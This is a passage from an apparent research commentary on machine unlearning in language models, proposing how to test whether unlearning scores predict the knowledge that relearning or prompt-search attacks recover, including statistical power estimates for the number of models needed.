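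To show convincingly that a score can replace attacks, researchers would need to fix the score, its settings and its pass mark before running any attack, then use attacks that were not used to develop it. Chen, He and colleagues follow a related rule in their work on models that read images. Unless they state otherwise, they use separate data to generate attacks, calibrate them and evaluate the result. Researchers testing a score should measure how much more knowledge an attack recovers from the unlearned model than a retain model gains from the same attack, using a different score from the one under test. They should also use attacks of several strengths, so that the models do not all reach maximum recovery.

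For a score to predict what an attack recovers, its correlation with recovery would have to hold within methods as well as across them, among models that still work. The score would also have to improve on the forecast from the ordinary forgetting score, which CoFi fails to do on Llama-3.1-8B. A study needs about 16 independent models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.65, and about 62 for one of 0.35. Models that share a method and a base model add less evidence than independent ones.

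Lee, Kim and Jo already have much of the data needed to answer this question, because they computed the Depth Score and the output-based scores for 150 models and repeated the scoring after relearning. A first test of their claim would be to correlate the earlier Depth Score with the later gain in ES, separately for each of the eight methods. Later tests would have to include attacks outside the original study, because a score could accurately predict what one pass of fine-tuning recovers but not what a prompt search recovers.
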